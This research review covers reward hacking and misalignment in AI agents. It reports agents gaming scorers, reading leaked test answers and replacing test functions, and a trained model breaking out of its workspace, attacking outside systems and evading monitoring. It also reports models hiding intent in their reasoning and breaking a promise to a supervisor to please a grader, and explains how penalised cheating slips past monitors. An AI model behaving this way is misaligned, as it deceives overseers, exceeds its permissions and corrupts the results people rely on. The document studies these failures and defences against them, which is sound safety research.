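BaitBench tests whether agents exploit shortcuts in the data itself. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three prediction tasks from artificial tables with 50 measurements per row. The agent repeatedly edits a program and scores it on a public test set. The researchers then score its final program on a hidden set where the shortcut doesn't work. The shortcuts are:

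- Rows from the same source, such as one device, appear in both the training and public test sets. Each source adds its own hidden amount to the answer, so the agent can look up a source's past answers instead of predicting from the measurements.
- Each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer.
- The answers are coin flips, so the agent can do better than chance only by fitting the public answers.

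Seven agents made 180 runs each, half of them with a rule that warned against shortcuts like these. Two language models judged whether each final program exploited the shortcut:

| Model | Cheating without the rule | Cheating with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
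| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The combined rate was 57.1%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

The results without the rule are open to dispute because agents were told to get the lowest error on the public test, and an analyst who didn't know about the hidden test might reasonably use the source of each row as a clue. The 54.0% cheating rate with the rule is stronger evidence, since those agents were explicitly told to avoid such shortcuts. Many also recognised what they were doing. All but one of the models named the shortcut or questioned its validity in at least 88% of the runs that both judges called cheating. The coin-flip task produced much less cheating (16.3%) than the tasks with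 repeated sources (82.5%) or near-copies (72.5%).

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no recorded cheating on PostTrainBench but cheated in 62.2% of its BaitBench runs. A model that avoids using test questions when they are mentioned in the rules may still exploit a pattern when doing so looks like ordinary modelling.

### Protecting the environment

An isolated scorer runs outside the agent's workspace, from code that the agent can't edit. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested this protection separately and together with a block on reading test data during training. They ran scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks, and each combination gave the same result in every run:

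| Protection | Does editing the scorer work? | Does using test data work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated scorer | No | Yes |
| Blocked test data | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

When agents worked without a script, they tried to change the scoring procedure in half the runs, and no attempt succeeded against an isolated scorer. But the models were small, and any edit to the scoring program counted as an attempt, so some attempts may have been accidental. Isolating the scorer increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. The tests didn't cover agents that break out of the workspace.

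Fresh held-out data catches many exploits that an isolated scorer would reward. In BaitBench's two tasks with numerical answers, programs that exploited the shortcut had a median error 1.005 higher on the hidden data than on the public data, compared with a difference of 0.012 for other programs. This worked because the hidden data came from new sources and had no near-copies in the training set. A random sample of rows from the old sources would have rewarded programs for looking up those sources' past answers, as the public test did. Hidden data with the same known class balance as the public data would also miss the exploit that relied on that balance.

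The held-out data must also stay secret. PostTrainBench's tests were already on the internet, where the agents could find them. Even when the tests are secret, an agent can pass the visible checks and still fall far short of completing the task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a study of long coding tasks in which the gap between performance on visible and held-out tests grew with the size of the task.

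Limiting the number of submissions reduces how much an agent can gain by picking its luckiest score. In the example with a noise of one point, the average gain from luck would be 1.16 points with five scored runs, compared with 2.25 with 50. None of these benchmarks isolated the effect of such a limit. During training, limiting submissions in each rollout isn't enough, because the policy learns from all the rollouts. Si and colleagues' mathematics run scored 10,240 ideas on the same validation problems, which gives a policy many chances to learn the peculiarities of those problems. Changing the problems between updates would help, though it would make scores from different updates harder to compare.

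A designer can also plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method in text games. The researchers hid solutions in files available to the agent or left exploitable bugs in the game's code. Software detected any use of these shortcuts, so no person or language model had to interpret the agent's behaviour. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. In series of Wordle games where agents remembered earlier rounds, an agent that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

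Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks, including some that involve training models. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, then varied the warning in the prompt. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed these files:

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid a possible information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
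|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, a much larger effect than BaitBench's rule had. Opening a folder of answers is probably easier to recognise as cheating than using a pattern in the data. More specific warnings worked better, but designers can write them only for shortcuts they already know about.

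The detector records access to the files, but accessing them isn't always dishonest. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. The detector also misses every exploit the designer didn't plant, so the true rate of cheating could be higher.

Reviewing transcripts can in principle reveal exploits that nobody anticipated. Li and colleagues tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 records of AI research runs that all contain cheating. The cheating occurred naturally in 41 of them, and a language model inserted it into the other 128, partly because agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it. The median record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the cheating.

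The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were actually cheating. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 64.9 out of 100, and six of the other seven models scored below 53. The test is demanding because reviewers must find the exact commands, while a developer may only need to know whether a run contains cheating. But every record in the test contains cheating, so it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would wrongly accuse an honest agent.

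The verdict also depends on the reviewer. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second language model check 30 of the agents' papers, it passed twice as many as the original reviewer had.

They also built a program that tries to trace each number in a paper to the run that produced it. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. It could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers, but most of the rest were also traceable, so an uncertified number is a reason to look more closely, not a sign of cheating.

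### Cheating learned during training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat even if it almost never cheated before. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment that used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. A flaw in the environment let the model replace the function that tested its answers. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the flaw.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the flaw within about 80 to 100 updates. By the end, 79% of its answers passed only the model's own tests. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

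The researchers compared two ways to use a monitor that flags cheating. One subtracts a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer. The other, called screening, removes flagged answers from the update. With a monitor that was always right, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained in an environment without the flaw.

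A penalty makes cheating itself less likely. Screening was slightly less effective because it didn't discourage related behaviour. Correct answers that also replaced the tests still earned a reward, so the model continued to practise replacing them.

A penalty can still be too small if the monitor misses some cheating. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an undetected cheat also earns 1, and a detected cheat earns 0 after a penalty of 1. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, cheating earns 0.10 on average. On a hard problem where honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, they average only 0.05, so GRPO still favours cheating. Doubling the penalty would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.80. Something similar happened in one of three runs with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. The monitor missed a few cheats, and cheating then spread.

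Two realistic monitors gave mixed results. The first, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), was right only about 80% of the time during training. Models trained with the penalty still didn't cheat in the final test, but with screening, one of three runs learned to cheat. The second, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the model's answers. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, mostly because it flagged too many honest answers. It still caught about 85% to 95% of the cheating, so the penalty gave some protection, but the model learned less about programming. With screening, two of three runs learned to cheat.

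The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which presents cheating as acceptable or desired in the training prompt and then removes that instruction for testing. Some of the resulting models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that gave the best protection also reduced programming ability the most. These comparisons are rough because each method had only three runs, but penalties were the most reliable method tested.

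Some flaws are harder for models to learn to exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat on them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In *Steering RL Training*, one trick worked on every problem, which may explain much of the difference in how readily models learned to cheat. The model family also matters. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds of exploit in about 25% of cases without being asked, compared with less than 5% for Qwen 3 32B. EleutherAI also proposes placing a few easily exploitable "canary" problems in an evaluation set to detect when training begins to encourage cheating.

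The difficulty of the honest task affects how quickly a model learns a shortcut. The AI company Prime Intellect trained a model with 1 billion parameters to follow writing instructions and secretly rewarded it for using an unrelated word (*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, 2026). The word appeared in half of the responses after 47 updates when the instructions were trivially easy, after 38 when the model had to satisfy every instruction at once, which it almost never managed, and after 77 when it received partial credit for seven instructions.

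This fits how GRPO works, because when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, only the secret bonus makes their rewards differ. Being rare at first did little to stop a rewarded behavior from spreading. In a separate story-writing task, one word went from 0.16% of responses to 47.7% after 100 updates. Research environments can create the same conditions when the baseline is so strong that honest ideas almost never improve on it.

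## Does learning to cheat change the model's wider behaviour?

A policy that learns to report its luckiest seed produces worthless findings. It might learn only that trick, or it might learn something more general, such as to pursue a score whatever the developer intended. The risk of general learning matters here because research environments are hard to secure. More than a third of the repairs that Wang and colleagues made to their environments involved loopholes, and prompted agents cheated in over half of their BaitBench runs. A developer who trains a model on many such environments will probably reward cheating often.

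Most of the evidence on wider effects comes from coding tasks and other environments that companies use to train their commercial models. It doesn't cover research tasks separately, so any conclusion about research training is an inference.

### From faked tests to other misbehaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks that rewarded code for passing tests. The models could make the tests appear to pass by making every comparison come out as equal, ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, or altering the test report. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who later repeated the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report that the models learned about these tricks either from the prompt or from earlier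 training on invented documents that described them.

Models that discovered the tricks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved on unrelated tests, such as whether a model disrupts a system that monitors it or frames a colleague. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Training on the invented documents alone did not make the models more misaligned, which suggests that the reinforcement learning was responsible. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites the study as evidence that cheating could spread to research sabotage.

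MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread of undesirable behaviour with inoculation prompting, which presents a shortcut as acceptable in the training prompt. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but doing so no longer goes against the developer's wishes. Similarly, bluffing at poker needn't make someone dishonest elsewhere, because the rules allow it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a prompt narrows the gap between what the developer intends and what training rewards. The paper describes it as only a partial remedy, because undesirable behaviour can still spread.

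Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether the result holds for other models and training methods. They used four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and a variant of GRPO. When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. When the models knew about the tricks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved:

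| Model and run | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

In the first run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The researchers also trained control models in the same environments with the tricks disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control, but the evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker because its control also drifted towards misbehaviour. In two of the four models, the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result.

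The replication therefore supports a weaker claim than the original study did. Learning to cheat can make an open model misbehave elsewhere, but the effect varies widely between models and tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might show a stronger effect, and that the models they trained may have memorised the tricks without learning anything more general.

### A model that pursues the score

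In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a test with a much more capable model, about the size of Claude Opus. They trained it on 80 production environments they knew could be exploited. They meant this to show what ordinary training might plausibly produce if the company had not worked hard to prevent cheating.

After learning to cheat during training, the model broke out of its workspace in simulated cybersecurity tests and attacked outside systems without permission to get the answers. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack in the same tests. The trained model also tampered with its own reward, tried to avoid monitoring and gave dangerous advice to satisfy whatever was scoring its output.

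The model's written reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader or getting a high score. When there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving could not earn a high reward, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. This problem is narrower than general hostility to people, but harder to detect, because many ordinary alignment tests give the model no score to pursue.

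The experiment shows that rewarding cheating on a large scale can produce severe misbehaviour, but not that cheating caused the misbehaviour seen in commercial models. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. The company searched its training data for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single one. Some attempts during reinforcement learning contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on. Adding more environments that train for alignment made the reasoning less common.

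### Siding with the grader

A model that pursues a high score behaves the same as one that pursues what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents to give them different beliefs about the grader. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if the copies' behaviour then differs in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewards.

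The researchers could instead have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test and choose what it thinks the evaluator wants.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise:

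| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was usually honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who saw only that condition could easily conclude that training had made the model more honest.

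In 14 coding tests, documents gave different parties conflicting but harmless preferences, such as double quotation marks over single ones. As training continued, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing what the documents taught them.

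In a separate experiment, the researchers tested GPT-OSS-120B before and after it learned to cheat on tests. The average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's perceived preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This result most directly connects learning to cheat with becoming more responsive to graders.

The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same approach to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, but the model is open and well documented, and others can check the code and data. Olmo 3 may be too small, or its training too short, for the effect to appear. The o3 result could also depend on details of OpenAI's training that outsiders can't see.

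### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A behaviour can become more common during training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads when it occurs in the individuals that leave the most offspring. Applied to GRPO, the idea is roughly

change in a trait ∝ average of (advantage × trait)

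where the trait is 1 if a rollout shows it and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of four proposals, the advantages were −0.40, +0.08, +0.10 and +0.22. Suppose that the policy thought about how the scorer works before writing the last two. The average is (0.10 + 0.22) ÷ 4, or +0.08, so thinking about the scorer becomes more common, even if it had nothing to do with why those proposals did well. If it had occurred only in the failed proposal, the average would be −0.10 and the habit would fade. A trait that never appears can't spread at all.

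Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures, so that developers can find the ones that make misaligned traits more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one of them. *Physics of RL*, which uses a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

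A simplified example shows why. Suppose that each environment has its own trick, and that a model can also learn a general habit of working out what the scorer checks. The trick starts with odds of 1 to 100 against an ordinary attempt, and the general habit with odds of only 1 to 100,000. Each update that rewards one of them multiplies its odds by 1.1. After 100 updates, the odds are:

| Training | Trick for one environment | General habit |
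|---|---|---|
| 100 updates in one environment | 138 to 1 | 0.14 to 1 |
| One update in each of 100 environments | 0.011 to 1 | 0.14 to 1 |

With one environment, the trick is 1,000 times as common as the general habit. With 100 environments, each trick gets only one update, while the general habit benefits from every update and becomes about 12 times as common as any trick. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the environments could make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it was very unlikely at the start.

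This is a problem for the case for measured results. Its supporters want many different environments so that a model can't rely on tricks that work in only one. But training across many environments also rewards any habit that works in all of them, including careful debugging, good experimental design and studying the scorer. Removing loopholes would take away the reward for cheating, but reward-seeking could still spread, because a model that works out what a sound scorer checks also scores well. This argument is theoretical, and the o3 results don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues varied the amount of training and not the number of environments.

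### Penalties that hide cheating

Developers often detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning, where models sometimes openly state their plans. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that when models were penalised for such reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

Such a penalty may improve performance in the short run, but OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of the most capable models, because developers need that reasoning to spot cheating. If a company doesn't want users to see unfiltered reasoning, a separate model can summarise it or clean it up.

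Reasoning can also become misleading without such a penalty. Golechha and colleagues trained some models with a common technique that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. These models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. They also showed less misalignment on other tests. The researchers suspect that these models had memorised the trick and could use it without reasoning about it.

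Penalising a model for cheating is different from penalising it for writing about cheating. In the programming experiments in *Steering RL Training*, penalties for cheating worked better than the alternatives. But they depend on a monitor that makes mistakes, and Hu and colleagues warn that training against the monitor can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Their method, GRAFT, instead directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

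### From coding to research

In research environments, as in the ones in these studies, a program supplies the score, and the agent can often influence it in ways the designer didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives training on test data and faking test results as examples of behaviour that increasingly looks like it comes from a general motive to score well. If cheating on experiments has the same effect as cheating on code, a model trained in poorly secured research environments could become less trustworthy in other work too.

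Some research cheating is less obvious than altering a test report. An agent that tries 50 seeds and reports the best may not have broken any rule, and human researchers sometimes do the same. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that a model's understanding of what is allowed affects how far misbehaviour spreads. Overfitting that a model regards as normal practice might therefore harm its wider behaviour less than a trick it knows is forbidden, although the findings would be just as wrong. But agents often know that what they are doing is forbidden, as they did in most of the BaitBench runs where they cheated.

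Inoculation prompting also has a drawback for research. Telling a model that any way of raising the score is acceptable might protect its behaviour elsewhere, but the model would still be practising bad science. The developer would have to rely on it to work carefully once the permission was removed.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same research tasks, one with exploitable scorers and one with repaired scorers, and then compare them on unrelated tasks. Golechha and colleagues' control models provide this comparison for coding. For research, the test should include tasks that appear ungraded as well as tasks with an obvious grader, since Anthropic's model misbehaved in one situation and appeared aligned in the other.

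Low rates of cheating on standard tests would not show whether learning to cheat has changed a model's wider behaviour. The newest models do well on these tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score well on alignment tests because it is trying to please the grader.

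## Do measures of research judgement agree with experts and with outcomes?

A reward for research judgement can measure the wrong thing even if it has no loopholes. Researchers have compared models' judgement with three standards: what experts prefer, what the field later cites or pursues, and what works when someone tries it. If the same ideas usually did well by all three, a developer could train on whichever standard was cheapest to measure. The tests below used prompted models that had no training on the task.

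### What experts prefer

In August 2026, Baig and colleagues introduced TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), which measures how well models pick the safety research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which runs four-month projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, mostly by language models, left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

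Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. They also stated how confident they were.

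The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strongly confident judgements after discussion, a result based on 58 preferences. Averaging two partners' scores from before the discussion gave 57% agreement, so the discussion itself seems to have improved agreement.

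A language model sorted 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but they couldn't settle how much novelty should count.

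For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of these labels. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate compares two scores, one for each proposal, each drawn at random from researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the person who set the label. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

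Agreement limits what a model can learn from the labels. Suppose each pair has a right answer and every researcher finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 53% means each researcher is right only 62% of the time. At 77% agreement, each is right 87% of the time. About one label in eight is then wrong, so a model with perfect judgement would score about 87%. The filtering that made the labels more reliable also removed the close choices, where a research team most needs good judgement.

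The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. Kimi K3 agreed with 59%, Claude Opus 5 with 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 48%. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average. The models' scores average 52% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is close to what guessing would produce. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

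The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because the researchers whose judgements gave the 77% figure had discussed the proposals with a partner, while the models judged alone.

Some of the models' errors came from judging how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions had told both researchers and models not to focus on. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. On pairs from different questions, it scored 69% with the question visible and 61% without it.

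The models also gave little weight to novelty, though they could recognise it. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them which proposal was more novel, their answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but little relationship with the models' own preferences. Training could probably teach a model to give novelty more weight. That would raise its score on TASTE, but the model might only have learned what these ten people like.

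One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, which increases this risk. When given examples of past ratings, the models often looked for techniques that a particular researcher favoured. One model's output described a researcher's tendency to mark down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data.

Baig and colleagues also tried a more realistic test. In December 2025, they entered two proposals by an earlier AI system, which they had picked from 40, in the selection for the Fellows Program without telling the people who chose the projects. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last, but nobody noticed that an AI system had written them.

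### What the field cites or pursues

TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark discussed in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, measures taste by how quickly papers gather citations. Its developers selected 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by average citations per month over the first 15 months. Models then read descriptions of the ideas, without results, and chose between them in pairs. These choices produced a second ranking to compare with the citation ranking.

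Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at ranking papers by how quickly they would be cited, even when told that only fast citation mattered. Longer descriptions of the methods did not help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the papers' full introductions and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking correlated with the actual ranking at 0.525.

The developers call their own measure flawed. They chose it as a rough sign of how much a paper helped other researchers, but it favours improvements that are easy to reuse. The short descriptions may also leave out the technical details that made an idea useful. The developers were confident only that the models' taste was not superhuman, and would not conclude that it was worse than people's.

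The judges that Tong and colleagues trained predicted citations much better, choosing the more-cited paper about 80% of the time. The difference may come from the choice of papers as well as the training. All 38 papers in TastyBench are on one narrow topic, so knowing which topics are popular helps a model little.

*Eliciting Research Taste* tests models against the next steps that authors recommend in their own papers. A model reads a project's goal and main results, then chooses between a direction the authors recommended and one from a similar paper. The 80 pairs come from 19 machine-learning papers published after the models' stated training cutoffs. The paper rejects citations as a standard because they take years to arrive and reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of research.

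Each of the eight models saw every pair in both orders. They chose the authors' direction both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random choices, and the alternative both times on 15.0% to 36.2%. The alternative is a real plan from related work and may be the better one, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake. On 24 pairs, at least half of the models chose it both times. The authors' recommendations are only stated plans, which they or others may never carry out.

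In a small pilot, ten people with a median of three years' experience in machine learning chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would give 50%. The models chose the authors' direction 55% to 76% of the time when each order is counted separately. The comparison is rough because the people answered only 23 of the 80 pairs, but it provides no evidence that people agree with authors more often than models do.

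Always choosing the direction closer in meaning to the project description would match the authors' choice on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), a higher rate than any of the models achieved. A model trained to predict the authors' choice could therefore earn a high reward by picking the direction that most resembles the current project, without assessing whether that direction is worth pursuing.

### What works when someone tries it

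Experts often judge ideas before anyone has tested them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much their ratings change afterwards. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, without saying where it came from. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude-3.5-Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. Expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, then rated the finished work on a scale from 1 to 10:

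| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas had significantly higher ratings on all four measures. Afterwards they had lower ratings on all four, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. The larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings was statistically significant.

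Reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed that the method would work. Once they could see the experiments, they noticed poor results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas also included more than the researchers could carry out. For six ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed evaluations by human participants with automatic ones, but excluding these six did not change the conclusions.

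Ratings of individual ideas before and after were mostly weakly related. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

This study is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI ideas, because Claude-3.5-Sonnet is an old model and all the ideas were about prompting language models. Its evidence about reviewers is less dated, since experts still have to guess whether an untested proposal will work. The study is also limited because it judged outcomes by reviewers' opinions of the results rather than by measuring success directly.

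Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test with smaller decisions and newer models. The company examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models saw the work up to each of these moments and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

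These figures do not mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 80% of the time, independently. When the researcher chose badly, the model would still choose well 80% of the time, so it would look much better at those moments despite being equally good overall.

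Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If that rate holds for Mythos Preview and a share d of all decisions are detours, its overall rate would be

0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model would do better 24% of the time. It would reach 50% only if detours made up more than two-thirds of all decisions. Both models were tested on the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that judgement about the next step is improving.

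Even a judge that knows the outcome has to guess what would have happened if the researcher had followed the model's suggestion. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an article in an investor's newsletter, calls this the selective labels problem. When a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, only that one produces a result. Here, the judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any flaws in it could not have shown up.

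### The range of ideas

Comparing two ideas at a time can't reveal whether a model keeps proposing the same kind. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared whole collections of ideas. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model extracted each paper's main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and proposed ideas of their own. Another model sorted all the ideas by the reason for the study and the type of method:

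| Type of idea | Human papers | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The reason is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| The method combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Low quality doesn't fully explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were rated slightly more specific and less generically worded than the human ones, but still concentrated on connecting and combining. Longer reasoning increased this concentration in both models on which Chen and colleagues tested it. With reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that aimed to connect separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%.

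They also had a model reduce each idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of ideas from the two models in this analysis and 2.35% of human ideas. Human ideas more often replaced one part of an existing method. The verb was "replace" in 9.13% of human ideas and 0.92% of the models' ideas.

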